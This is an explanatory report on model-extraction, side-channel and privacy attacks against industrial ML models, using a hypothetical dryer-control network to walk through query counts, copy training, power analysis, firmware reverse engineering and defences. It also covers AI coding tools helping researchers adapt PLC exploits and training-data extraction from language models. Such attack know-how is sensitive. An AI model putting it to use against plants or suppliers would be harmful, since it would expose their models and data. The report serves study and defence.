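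The conclusions about the dryer in this paragraph are inferred, not tested by experiment. The dryer network is easier to recover than most of those above because it has only 32 units in one hidden layer and returns a temperature instead of a label. Locating a kink to within a billionth of the starting interval takes about 30 queries, each of which halves the interval. Measuring the twelve weights and their relative signs takes about 50 more. At 80 queries per unit, the whole network takes about 2,600, or perhaps 10,000 allowing for units that are found more than once. The dryer makes nearly that many requests in a day. An intruder with the plant's login to a cloud service could probably recover the network if the service accepts any twelve numbers and returns the setpoint unrounded.

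Rounding would make the parameters much harder to recover. Many of the attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits. The dryer's four-byte parameters carry about seven, which may be enough for a single hidden layer. But a service might round the setpoint to a tenth of a degree. In the two-unit example, a step of 0.01 from the kink at x = 1 changes the output by only 0.02, which rounds to zero, so the kink disappears. A step of 1 gives the correct answer of 2, but a step of 4 crosses the other kink and wrongly gives 1.25. With 32 units, the kinks may lie so close together that no step is both large enough to change the rounded output and small enough to isolate one unit.

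Someone outside the cloud service has a bigger problem because they can't choose the readings. An intruder who can fake the humidity signal controls only one of the twelve inputs, and the sensor's electronics may round that one too. The real readings also move together, because wetter powder makes the exhaust air more humid, so many combinations never occur. The plant's many records rarely contain three points in a row across a kink with every other input constant. They are better suited to training an approximate copy.

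The plant's normal operating range can also hide units in the way Ito and colleagues describe. If a unit switches off only during a cold start, it will look like a straight line in records of ordinary production. A copy based on those records will be unreliable in the unusual conditions that matter most to a saboteur.

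## Query experiments: training a copy from a model's inputs and outputs

An attacker needs much less information from the original model to make an approximate copy than an exact one. Rounding the setpoint hides the kinks in the dryer's network, but a second network trained on the rounded setpoints may still match the original's output to within a fraction of a degree.

### How to train a copy

The copier collects inputs x₁ to x_N, records the original's output f(x) for each one, and trains a second model, g. In the notation of Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, training looks for the g that minimises

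ℓ(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(g(x_N), f(x_N))

where ℓ measures the gap between two outputs. For the dryer, ℓ could be the squared difference in degrees. This is ordinary training, except that the answers come from somebody else's model. The copy can have a different number of layers or be another kind of model altogether.

The copier then compares the two models on inputs not used in training. Measuring accuracy requires the right answers, such as the temperature that would have dried each batch best, while measuring fidelity requires only the original's outputs. A common fidelity score for numerical outputs is R², which is 1 minus the copy's mean squared error divided by the variance of the original's outputs. A copy with a high R² can still make errors that matter to a plant. If the dryer's setpoint has a standard deviation of five degrees, a copy with an R² of 0.99 is typically half a degree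 off.

The score also depends on which inputs the copier tests. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested copies separately on data resembling the original model's training set and on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. For the dryer, the evenly drawn inputs would include combinations that rarely or never occur in the plant, such as dry powder with very humid exhaust.

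### Results from 2016 to 2026

Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, whose commercial services let customers train models and query them online. They had trained the target models in their own accounts. Four attacks took 650 to 4,013 queries and 70 seconds to 35 minutes, and each copy matched the original on every input tested. At BigML's minimum rates, the largest attack would have cost from about 40 cents to $20, depending on the subscription.

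Some of these attacks solved equations instead of training a copy. Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, adds its weighted inputs to a constant and converts the sum into a probability p. Calculating ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the sum, so each query gives the attacker one linear equation in the weights and the constant. A fault detector of this kind with twelve inputs has twelve weights and one constant, so 13 queries would normally be enough to find them all if the service returned unrounded probabilities.

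Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker who already has suitable data can copy a model with far fewer queries. Their target model identified digits in photographs of house numbers with 97.4% accuracy. A copy trained in the usual way on 4,000 of the target's outputs reached 94.3%. Another copy reached 95.8% with only 250 outputs, because the researchers also trained it on tens of thousands of images they had not submitted to the target. Those images came from the target's own training set, which few attackers would have, but a competitor with a similar dryer has plenty of sensor readings.

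Their work also shows the limits of copying a model by training. On a set of clothing images, copies trained on the target's exact training data agreed with the target on only 93.4% of test images and 60.2% of random inputs. The copies differed because training involves chance, such as the random starting weights, and because the data did not determine how a model should respond to inputs far from any example.

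Many of the models copied in *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) take a short list of numbers, which makes them closer in form to those in a plant. The attack, also called CUTPURSE, starts from a few real inputs and generates varied but plausible new ones. It then takes pairs of inputs that received different answers and searches between them for the point where the answer changes. Finally, it varies individual inputs around typical values. The table shows how often the copies agreed with the originals on two datasets after at most 1,000 queries.

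| Kind of model | 7 inputs, 17 categories | 16 inputs, 10 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| Naive Bayes (weighs the evidence from each input separately) | 75.4% | 84.1% |
| Nearest neighbours (follows the most similar training cases) | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| Decision tree (asks a series of yes-or-no questions) | 89.9% | 49.6% |
| Random forest (takes a vote among many trees) | 91.3% | 73.4% |

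The results vary widely even though those copying the model had the advantage of knowing what kind of model it was, seeing the probability of every category and starting with data like the original's. A supplier therefore can't use someone else's experiment to determine how many queries are safe to allow.

None of these targets returns a temperature. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, gave its simulated copier 500 queries and scored the copies by R². According to the paper, hundreds of queries may be enough to copy a function that is smooth, nearly linear or has few inputs, while complicated functions generally need many more. The dryer network has few inputs, so copying it probably takes relatively few queries, but this is a rule of thumb.

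### Industrial targets

Researchers have rarely tried to copy industrial models. *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) is perhaps the closest published case to copying a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity no instrument measures. The target model predicted numerical values from a series of air-quality measurements, and the copy needed only a small amount of data to achieve a correlation close to the original's. However, a constant offset doesn't affect correlation, so a copy of a dryer's soft sensor could get a perfect score even if its temperature estimates were always two degrees too high.

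Researchers have done more work on learned control policies, which choose an action for each state of a system. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) showed that attackers can copy a policy with imitation learning, a standard way of training a program to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) proves that copying a policy can be treated as imitation learning, provided both search the same set of candidate policies. Anyone copying a controller can therefore use methods that robotics researchers developed for legitimate purposes.

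*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) studies an attacker who can only watch the controller. The attacker knows roughly how the system behaves and what reward the controller was trained to maximise, and uses this to list the controllers that training could have produced. The attacker then observes 150 actions of the real controller and discards every candidate that differs from them by more than a set tolerance. For a simulated pendulum, this cut 2,047 candidates to about four on average. In one run, two candidates remained, and the better one stayed within the tolerance on random states from the whole range.

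In a second simulation, a car had to climb out of a valley. Three candidates remained after one of the runs, and all three matched the observed actions. One exceeded the tolerance elsewhere, but the attacker could not have identified it from the observations alone.

As it stands, this method would not scale to the dryer. Its guarantee requires the attacker to cover the possible parameter values with a grid, and even two values for each of the 449 parameters would make about 10¹³⁵ combinations. An attacker with the dryer's records wouldn't need the method, because millions of examples are enough to train a copy directly.

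The image experiments show that unlabelled data reduces the number of queries needed, and that a copy's agreement with the original on familiar inputs is poor evidence that the two agree on unfamiliar ones. Both findings probably hold for plant models too, since neither depends on the inputs being pictures. The query counts can't be applied to the dryer, because a photograph can have more than 150,000 input values and the dryer has twelve, and because agreement on a category can't be converted into an error in degrees.

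### Copying from a plant's records

Anyone who has the dryer's records can train a copy without sending a query. This could be one of the plant's engineers, a contractor who maintains the database or an intruder who has downloaded it. The supplier's query counter would show nothing unusual, because the plant requested each recorded setpoint to run the dryer.

Control engineers do something similar in system identification, where they fit a mathematical model to a process's recorded inputs and outputs. They might raise a burner's setpoint by five degrees and record how the exhaust temperature changes. Copying the dryer network is easier in one respect, because the network always gives the same setpoint for the same twelve readings. A complete record therefore contains its exact outputs, without the noise and delay in a physical process's response.

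A passive copier has to work with whatever data the plant recorded, whereas engineers running an identification test can disturb the process to reveal how it works. The dryer's three million records a year contain much less information than three million independent readings would, because readings taken ten seconds apart are nearly identical. If conditions changed noticeably only once an hour, a year would supply fewer than 9,000 distinct situations. Plant databases also often save space by storing a reading only when it has changed by a certain amount, which makes the recorded input-output pairs less accurate.

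Readings that move together cause a deeper problem. Suppose that, within the normal range, the network calculates

setpoint = 100 + 3 × moisture − humidity

and that the exhaust humidity happens always to be twice the moisture. The records then fit this formula perfectly, but they fit "100 + moisture" and "100 + 0.5 × humidity" equally well. At a moisture of 10 and a humidity of 20, all three give 110 degrees. If the humidity sensor then sticks at 20 while the moisture rises to 14, the original gives 122 degrees and the two copies give 114 and 110. No amount of further data from normal operation would reveal the difference.

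A related technique recovers a PLC's ordinary control logic from its recorded behaviour. *SRLR* (2025) describes a program that searches for readable rules linking sensors to actuators, so that a plant can detect attacks that break them. On data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, the program caught attacks on actuators but also raised some false alarms, including one involving a relationship it had found between a valve and a flow sensor. The paper contrasts this approach with a neural system-identification method, which can predict the system's behaviour numerically but gives operators no clear rule to check. A trained copy of the dryer network has the same drawback, since it may reproduce the setpoints without anyone understanding why.

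Even so, a copy trained on records could be good enough for temporary use if a plant's supplier disappears, as long as operators set the temperature themselves during cold starts and sensor faults.

### What explanations give away

A service may return an explanation with each output, which someone copying the model can also use. A gradient explanation lists how much the output would change if each input rose slightly. For the dryer network, a single response would then contain the setpoint and twelve slopes, enough to derive the network's exact formula for nearby readings up to the next kink. Without the explanation, a copier would need about 13 queries. If the service rounded the setpoint but not the slopes, the explanation would also undo much of the protection that rounding gives against exact recovery.

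A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered a decision. For example, a fault detector might report that its alarm would have cleared if a pump's vibration had been 4.1 instead of 4.6. This gives someone copying the model a point close to the boundary between the two answers. CUTPURSE has to find such points by querying eight points between each pair of inputs. Ezzeddine (2024), in *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems*, reports successfully copying models by training on counterfactuals.

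The most familiar explanations, which score each input's importance, seem to help a copier less. Magara and colleagues tested two common methods, SHAP and LIME. Choosing which inputs to vary by SHAP's ranking instead of at random lowered fidelity by an average of 0.16 percentage points across 30 combinations of dataset and model. Individual results ranged from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 9.8. The researchers tested only the ranking, so the sizes of the scores might still help a copier.

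LIME also reports a range for each input, such as "moisture between 12% and 15%". Using the ends of these ranges increased a copy's fidelity by up to 41 points. By default, LIME sets the ends by dividing a background dataset into quarters, so they contain no information about the model itself. Copiers who calculated quarters from their own data did about as well, except when that data covered only about a third of the categories. In that case, the service's ranges gave them 5.4 points more fidelity on average. A competitor whose records lack whole operating conditions might also benefit from the service's ranges.

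Operators have good reasons to ask for explanations. Ezzeddine considers them essential where decisions have serious consequences, and the operators at Yokkaichi had to judge valve movements they had not expected. A supplier worried about copying could keep gradients and counterfactuals off its remote interface and still show operators which readings influenced a setpoint most. Withholding that ranking would probably make the plant less safe, and if the results for classifiers also hold for controllers, it would probably do little to stop a copier. The plant's own staff already have enough records to make an approximate copy without explanations.

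### Defences and what they cost a plant

A supplier can limit how many queries a customer sends, but a controller queries constantly. At the dryer's normal rate, someone copying the model with the plant's login could send CUTPURSE's 1,000 queries in less than three hours. Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can also spread queries over several accounts. A limit tight enough to hinder attackers could cut off the dryer when its software resends requests after a network fault.

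Giving less detailed answers has a mixed record as a defence against copying. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models that returned only a class label, without confidence scores. Their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that agreed with the originals on over 99% of possible inputs. Jagielski and colleagues limited a large image classifier to its five highest scores and found that this hardly affected the copies. Rounding the dryer's setpoint to a tenth of a degree introduces an error of at most 0.05 degrees, which a copier can ignore. Rounding to five degrees would hinder the copier more, but the burner would then jump between widely spaced temperatures.

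The supplier could add random noise to the answers instead. If the noise had a standard deviation of one degree and changed with every query, a copier could reduce it to a tenth of a degree by sending the same readings 100 times and averaging the answers. Always adding the same noise to the answer for the same readings prevents this, but training on many similar readings still averages out much of the noise. The burner also has to follow the noisy setpoints.

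A more general problem with altering the outputs is that someone training a copy on the plant's records learns from the same outputs that legitimate users receive. Zhao and colleagues describe the ideal defence as one that makes the copy as inaccurate as possible while keeping those users' outputs within an average error of ε. If an average error of half a degree is acceptable for running the plant, a copy that reproduces the altered setpoints is acceptable too.

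Detectors look for queries that don't resemble normal use. Magara and colleagues cite PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues designed to spot unusual sets of queries. A copier can respond by keeping queries close to real data. CUTPURSE already discards generated inputs that are too far from its starting examples, although the purpose is to keep them realistic. Copying from records sends no extra queries to detect. Detection also causes false alarms at the plant, since a cold start or a failed sensor produces readings that the service seldom receives. A service that automatically blocked unusual queries would withhold the dryer's setpoints when operators most need help.

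Watermarking aims to prove theft afterwards. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the main approaches. In one version, the supplier trains the model to give odd outputs for a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives them too. The secret inputs are hard to choose for a controller. If they are readings the dryer can produce, it will sometimes receive a deliberately wrong setpoint. But readings it can't produce will never appear in the plant's records, so a copy trained on those records will have no examples of the watermark to learn from.

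## Hardware experiments: reading a model from the device that runs it

Query attacks and training a copy on records don't require access to the model's internals. When the model runs on a plant's own server or in a device, all its parameters are on the premises. An attacker may be able to copy them directly or infer them by measuring the chip that runs the model.

### Copying the stored model

Anyone with access to an unencrypted model file on the plant's server can copy the dryer network's 449 parameters instantly. In a PLC or a smart sensor, the parameters are part of the firmware, the software that the manufacturer installs in the device. Standard model formats record the size and order of the layers along with the weights, so anyone who has the file can usually run the model immediately. If the supplier has compiled the network into the firmware instead, the attacker has to find the 449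 numbers in a much larger program and work out where each one belongs in the network.

Analysing firmware takes skill, but AI tools are reducing the labour. In 2026, the security company Forescout used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to adapt an attack on one WAGO PLC to a similar PLC. The researchers started with the working attack, the second PLC's firmware and the PLC itself, and were eventually able to run their own code on it without a password. According to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, this took 8 hours 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in fees for using the AI model. But these figures cover only the final stage of development, which the team spread over several days, according to Forescout's report as quoted in Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours*.

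The tool also needed a lot of expert help. In one session, it misread the vulnerable part of the program and produced an attack that didn't work. In later sessions, the researchers steered it away from dead ends, supplied missing firmware details and pointed to where the flaw was. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* judged the effort impractical for criminals, and the expert's time is surely a bigger obstacle than the cost of about $500.

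Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) describes a larger Forescout study that used AI to look for flaws in ten pieces of networking software found in industrial and other equipment. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project. This comparison overstates the time saved, because Forescout had already studied seven of the ten and the 90 hours exclude building the system. The system found only 33 of the 82 known flaws that the researchers used to test it. Automated inspection cost about six times as much when the researchers had only compiled software, which is usually all that an outsider can get from a device.

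In *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*, Zaltzman (2026) of Claroty tested how quickly an AI agent could reproduce three flaws that the company had already found in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. "Root" means full control of a device, which normally includes being able to read its memory and any model stored there.

These experiments show that an expert can now analyse a controller's firmware with less labour, so it is riskier for a supplier to assume that the work is too tedious for a thief. None of the experiments went on to copy an AI model or measured how many industrial devices store their models unencrypted.

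### Inferring a weight from power use

Correlation power analysis can find a model's weights even when the supplier has locked the device so that nobody can read its memory. The chip still has to multiply inputs by weights, and the power it draws depends slightly on the numbers it handles. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the chip's power use would vary with different inputs, and keeps the guess that best fits many recorded power traces. Cryptographers have long used the technique to extract secret keys. It only requires measurements, unlike a fault attack, which disturbs the chip and can alter its weights.

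A common assumption is that power use rises with the number of ones in a result's binary form. In a simplified example, a chip multiplies an unknown weight by inputs of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the attacker measures power use of 21, 20, 41 and 30 in arbitrary units. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 9, 15 and 21. In binary these are 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. These counts have a correlation of 0.998 with the measurements. A weight of 5 would give counts of 2, 4, 3 and 3 and a correlation close to zero, so the attacker rejects it.

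A weight of 6 fits exactly as well as 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The attacker can usually tell such weights apart at the next step, when the chip adds another product to the first and the two guesses give different totals.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues explain in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that the attacker has to work through the network in order. The attacker needs the earlier weights to predict the running total for the next one, and the earlier layers to calculate the inputs to the next layer, so an early mistake can spoil later guesses. Real traces also contain noise from everything else the chip is doing, so four measurements are never enough.

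### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

Batina and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in 2019 under the name CSI-NN. They measured the radio emissions of a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as full reverse engineering of an unknown network that ran one operation at a time. The attack recovered the weights and biases through correlation and used timing to identify the function each unit applied to its sum.

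Qaiss and colleagues are more critical of the research that followed from CSI-NN, writing that these attacks generally worked on toy examples or, at most, on the first two layers of larger networks. As far as they know, nobody has extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device, which runs the model locally instead of in the cloud. Both descriptions can be right, since a toy network can be recovered in full.

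In 2025, Horvath and colleagues extended the method to graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Their attack, BarraCUDA, targeted the first two layers of a network on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, and needed millions of traces. A simulation that Qaiss and colleagues matched to the experiment suggests that the attack recovered about 86% of the 864 weights it targeted in the first layer and 76% of the 288 in the second. The network was untrained and had random weights. The researchers also used the true values of earlier weights when working out later ones, so mistakes could not build up.

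In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a newer Jetson, but did not report recovering the second layer. Their main improvement was to predict the combined power use of a group of parallel calculations that share a weight, whereas BarraCUDA had modelled only one calculation. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. Combining three such measurements reduced this to about 10,000 for one of the weights. Each weight was an 8-bit integer, with only 256 possible values. The researchers also simplified the calculation by setting three of every four inputs to zero. Someone with their own copy of the device could do that, but readings from a working dryer would not follow that pattern.

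Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna one metre from a desktop GPU, behind glass, while it ran a version of the Llama language model with about a billion parameters. They targeted three weights, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. Using two million traces, they ranked the correct values for the three weights first, fifth and twelfth out of 5,106 candidates. They say this has little practical use yet.

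Radio emissions can also reveal what a language model is generating. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 known keywords its model was producing. They had trained their system on about 84,500 traces, fixed the processor's speed and used a signal, which a real eavesdropper would not have, to mark the right moment in each trace. Still, a plant that runs a language model locally for privacy should restrict who can get close to the machine.

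### Why deep networks are hard to copy this way

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect equipment to separate the difficulty of measuring from the difficulty of copying the networks themselves. This attacker knows the network's layout and sees exactly how many bits flip each time the chip updates a running total. With fewer than ten such traces, the attacker could recover a key for AES, a standard cipher. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to make an approximate copy of each network about as accurate as the original.

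| Image classifier | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the difference between them comes mainly from depth. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The ResNet-18 attack used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than $5,000, and failed in the second-to-last layer. Exact recovery was harder still, and even with 150,000 traces the attacker got some of the small network's weights wrong.

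Rounding is one cause. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, the nearest values that the chip can store are about 0.008 apart. If a running total stands at 8 and the next product is either 0.002 or 0.003, the chip stores 8 in both cases. Its power use is identical, so the attacker can't tell which weight was used. The problem gets worse in long sums because the total tends to grow. Rounding also helps the attacker, because an error too small to show up in the traces often doesn't change the copy's output.

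The data also becomes less varied in deeper layers. If the input to a weight were always 2, every guess at the weight would predict constant power use, and the attacker would have nothing to correlate. A classifier gradually discards the details that distinguish one picture of a cat from another, and its ReLUs turn many values into zeros. Thousands of different pictures may then produce only a few distinct inputs to a weight deep in the network. Real photographs preserved more variety than random inputs, which several earlier attacks had used.

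Qaiss and colleagues then added noise. The attack on the small network needed about 200,000 traces at a low noise level and 400,000 at twice that level. At four times the level, 800,000 were not enough. To find a realistic level, they adjusted the noise until their simulation matched BarraCUDA's results. This level was more than 50 times higher than the highest of the three. They then attacked a trained network with 12.24 million traces and let mistakes carry over from one weight to the next. Bitwise accuracy, or how much of the result matched the original bit for bit, was 33.9% in the first layer and 1.74% in the second. From this, they conclude that the first layer alone requires more than ten million traces.

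### Small models and the limits of the simulation

Some attacks need far fewer than ten million traces. Kraken recovered a complete first layer from physical measurements with a small fraction of that number, helped by chosen inputs and integer weights. Integer arithmetic avoids the floating-point rounding that hampered the simulated attacker. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer models to future work, but Brosch and colleagues consider them a reasonable assumption for edge devices because they are easier to run with limited resources.

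The noise estimate also comes from a single experiment on a GPU. Brosch and colleagues calculated how well an attacker could pick out one multiplication unit while others worked alongside it. Once more than 16 units ran in parallel, the signal fell towards zero relative to the other units' power use. A simple microcontroller performs one multiplication at a time, so its weights should be easier to read.

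*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) studies the target most like the dryer network. That network has seven inputs, two small hidden layers, three outputs and 67 weights in all, and it runs on a common type of microcontroller. The researchers recovered all 32 bits of one weight in 99% of attempts with 171 traces and in every attempt with 263 or more. At the dryer's normal rate, collecting 171 traces would take less than half an hour.

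The figure of 171 does not include the 50,000 traces that Fillo and colleagues first recorded from the same board while it ran networks with known random weights. Those traces showed them how the board's power use varied with the numbers it handled. A real attacker would have to practise on one device and attack another, which might work less well. Fillo and colleagues also chose the easiest weight in the network, the first one the chip uses, and controlled the input that the chip multiplied by it.

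An attacker could plausibly recover the whole dryer network from a microcontroller, although nobody has shown this. The network has only one hidden layer, so depth is hardly a problem. Each hidden unit adds up just 12 products, and 32-bit numbers lose far less to rounding than 16-bit ones. An attacker could also use the same traces for many weights if each trace covered the whole calculation.

For a network this small, though, power analysis may take more work than necessary. An attacker who can choose the readings and see unrounded setpoints could probably recover the network with a few thousand queries. Side channels become more useful if the device rounds the setpoint or sends it to the burner controls without displaying it. An attacker can also combine the two methods. Qaiss and colleagues cite a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses radio emissions to detect which ReLUs are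 active. Some of the hard-label experiments had taken that information from inside the model, so a probe could supply part of what a remote attacker lacks.

### Protecting the model inside a device

Encrypting the stored model (encryption at rest) stops a thief who has only a copied disk or a downloaded firmware file. But the device has to decrypt the model to use it, so it needs access to the key. An intruder with full control of the device may be able to use that key, or read the model from memory once the device has decrypted it. If every unit the supplier sells contains the same key, breaking into one exposes the model in all of them.

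Hiding the key in the firmware is a weak defence. *A Decade After Stuxnet* (2023), an analysis of a Siemens software controller, reports that substantial efforts to disguise the keys and code used for communication added no effective security. Those keys protected messages rather than a model, but anyone who can take the firmware apart can look for either kind of key.

Secure boot is meant to stop an intruder from installing altered firmware that sends the model out. The device checks the manufacturer's digital signature on each piece of software before running it. These checks depend on a first step that nobody can change, called the root of trust. Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* reports that these PLCs lacked a root of trust, which could let attackers load their own firmware. Secure boot also doesn't protect against flaws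 in genuine firmware, such as the one Forescout exploited in the WAGO controller.

Neither measure hides the chip's power use. Masking does so by splitting each sensitive number into random parts. The chip might process 23 as two separate numbers, 9 and 14 in one run and 31 and −8 in the next, so neither part alone reveals the original. Shuffling changes the order of the calculations between runs. Horvath and colleagues expect both to hinder an attacker considerably but did not test them. Cryptographers have defeated masking by combining measurements of the separate parts. Metal shielding would block a distant antenna but is less effective against someone who can open the case.

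Masking's extra calculations could be a serious burden for a model that analyses video, but the dryer's chip has ten seconds to multiply a few hundred numbers. It would probably finish in time even if masking made the model run 100 times slower.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that other software, including the operating system, should not be able to read. It could hide the model from an intruder who had taken over the rest of the device. But the calculations inside it still take time, use power and fetch data from memory. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes attacks on other hardware that exploit signs of this kind of activity. One worked out the layout and parameters of encrypted models on specialised AI chips by observing how the chips accessed memory. Others recovered a network's layout by timing its use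 of the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share.

A trusted execution environment doesn't necessarily hide these patterns, so a supplier has to check what its processor reveals. This is easier for the dryer network than for most. If its program reads the same 449 parameters in the same order for every setpoint, the memory access pattern reveals how many units the network has but not their weights. The supplier would still need to mask the power use of the multiplications.

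## Privacy experiments: what a model reveals about a plant's data

A supplier trains a model on records from real plants. Someone who copies the model, or can only query it, may therefore learn something about those plants.

### What a plant could lose

The dryer's training records pair moisture and humidity readings with the temperatures that produced good powder, from which a competitor could work out a recipe and its operating range. Production volumes would reveal throughput, gaps would show when the line stops, and fault labels would show how often the equipment breaks down. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* that detailed electricity records can reveal when people are at home and which devices they use. A plant's power consumption could similarly reveal its shifts.

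| Attack | What the attacker tries to learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, in the narrow sense | Typical inputs, or the missing part of a known record | The moisture behind a particular setpoint |
| Membership inference | Whether the training set included a certain record or customer | Whether the supplier trained on one plant's records from March |
| Property inference | A fact about the training set as a whole | The share of runs that ended in a fault |
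| Verbatim recall | Exact text from training documents | A recipe from a manual used to tune a language model |

There is little evidence on industrial data. In 2025, Johansson and colleagues described membership inference against forecasting models as largely unexplored. Meijer, Huang and colleagues wrote in *TS-Inverse* (2025) that they knew of no earlier attempt to rebuild time series from the updates that participants exchange in joint training. The closest experiments use electricity records, chip designs and simulated pumps.

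### Working backwards from an output

In the formal definition in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), an inversion attack can draw on prior knowledge as well as the model. One way to use both is to search for the input x that minimises

[f(x) − y]² + λ × D(x)

where y is an output the attacker has observed, D(x) measures how far x is from what the attacker considers typical, and λ sets how much that matters.

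Suppose again that the dryer's setpoint is 100 + 3 × moisture − humidity. The attacker sees a setpoint of 110 and knows that moisture is usually about 12 and humidity about 16. D(x) is the sum of the squared distances from those two values, and λ is tiny, so the attacker considers only inputs that give almost exactly 110. Of these, a moisture of 9 and a humidity of 17 have the lowest D(x), which is 9 + 1 = 10. A moisture of 10 and a humidity of 20 also give 110, but D(x) is then 4 + 16 = 20. If those were the real readings, the attacker would guess wrong and could not tell. An attacker who already knew that the humidity was 20 would get the moisture exactly right.

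This line of research began with a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. According to *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (2022), the attackers had black-box access and used the model and the facts they knew about a patient to estimate the probability of each value of a hidden attribute. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published the attack that many later papers cite as the origin of model inversion. According to *ML-Doctor* (2021), an attacker with white-box access to a face-recognition model starts with an arbitrary image and keeps adjusting it until the model's score for a chosen person passes a threshold. The 2015 work also included a black-box version, which *ML-Doctor* did not test because it performed less well.

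It is debatable whether the warfarin attack revealed training data. Genes affect the right dose, so any accurate model has to contain that relation, and an attacker could use it to infer the genes of a patient whose record the developers never had. The dryer calculation also works on today's readings as well as old ones. A fair test would run the same attack on records outside the training set. If the attack did equally well on those, it would have revealed how the process works but nothing specific to the training data. That might be enough for a competitor, since the relation between moisture and temperature may be the trade secret.

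*The Dark Side* (2022) tried inversion on industrial design data. The target model used a chip's layout to predict how easily its wiring could be routed. The attacker had white-box access and roughly knew the model's output. The attack recovered the sizes and positions of all six large circuit blocks in the example shown, but also produced three that did not exist. The paper describes this performance as limited, given how much the attacker knew at the start.

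### Was this plant in the training set?

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced membership inference and tested it on models trained with Google's and Amazon's cloud services. The attacker trains imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data the attacker chooses. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can train another program to recognize how a model's outputs differ between records that were in its training data and records that were not.

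Johansson and colleagues attacked models that used 100 hours of a customer's electricity load to forecast the next 20 hours. Each model was trained on 20 customers, and the attacker tried to distinguish those customers from 20 others. The attacker knew the model's design and training procedure but could only query it. The paper describes the customers as households, but its minimum load works out to an average of about 50 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times what a home uses. The customers were probably businesses, which makes the results more relevant to plants.

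Recognising a single record was difficult. The best attack found 6.7% of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others, whereas guessing would have found 0.1%. Combining all of a customer's records worked much better. Against the more accurate of two forecasting models, the best attack identified an average of 73% of the training customers with no false alarms, although results varied a lot between runs. It identified 38% against the other model.

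Those figures are for an attacker who could train shadow models on data from the same 40 customers. When the attacker had data only from other customers, the best rates fell to 13% and 9%. Leakage also fell as the number of training customers rose, so a supplier with few clients should expect more leakage.

The comparison with unseen customers shows that these attacks detected something specific to the training data. But the attacker must already have a customer's records, so a competitor would learn little beyond the fact that the plant had supplied data. The method may be more useful to the plant, which could check whether a supplier had trained on its records without permission.

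<br>

Membership inference also helps attackers extract text from language models. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) cites research in which models memorised exact strings of sensitive data. As *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* notes, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that extracting training data can be reduced to membership inference. An attacker can generate a large amount of text with a model, then use a membership test to pick out the passages the model probably memorised.

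We can't tell from that research how often a model tuned on plant manuals would repeat them. A plant could test this by putting a long, random, invented batch code in a document before the supplier tunes the model on it, then prompting the tuned model with the words that precede the code. If the model completed the code correctly, that would be strong evidence of memorisation, because general knowledge wouldn't be enough to produce it.

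### Facts about the data as a whole

Property inference also uses shadow models. To estimate what share of the dryer's training runs were unusually hot, an attacker could train 100 networks on data with 10% hot runs and another 100 on data with 40%. The attacker would then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart and apply it to the real network.

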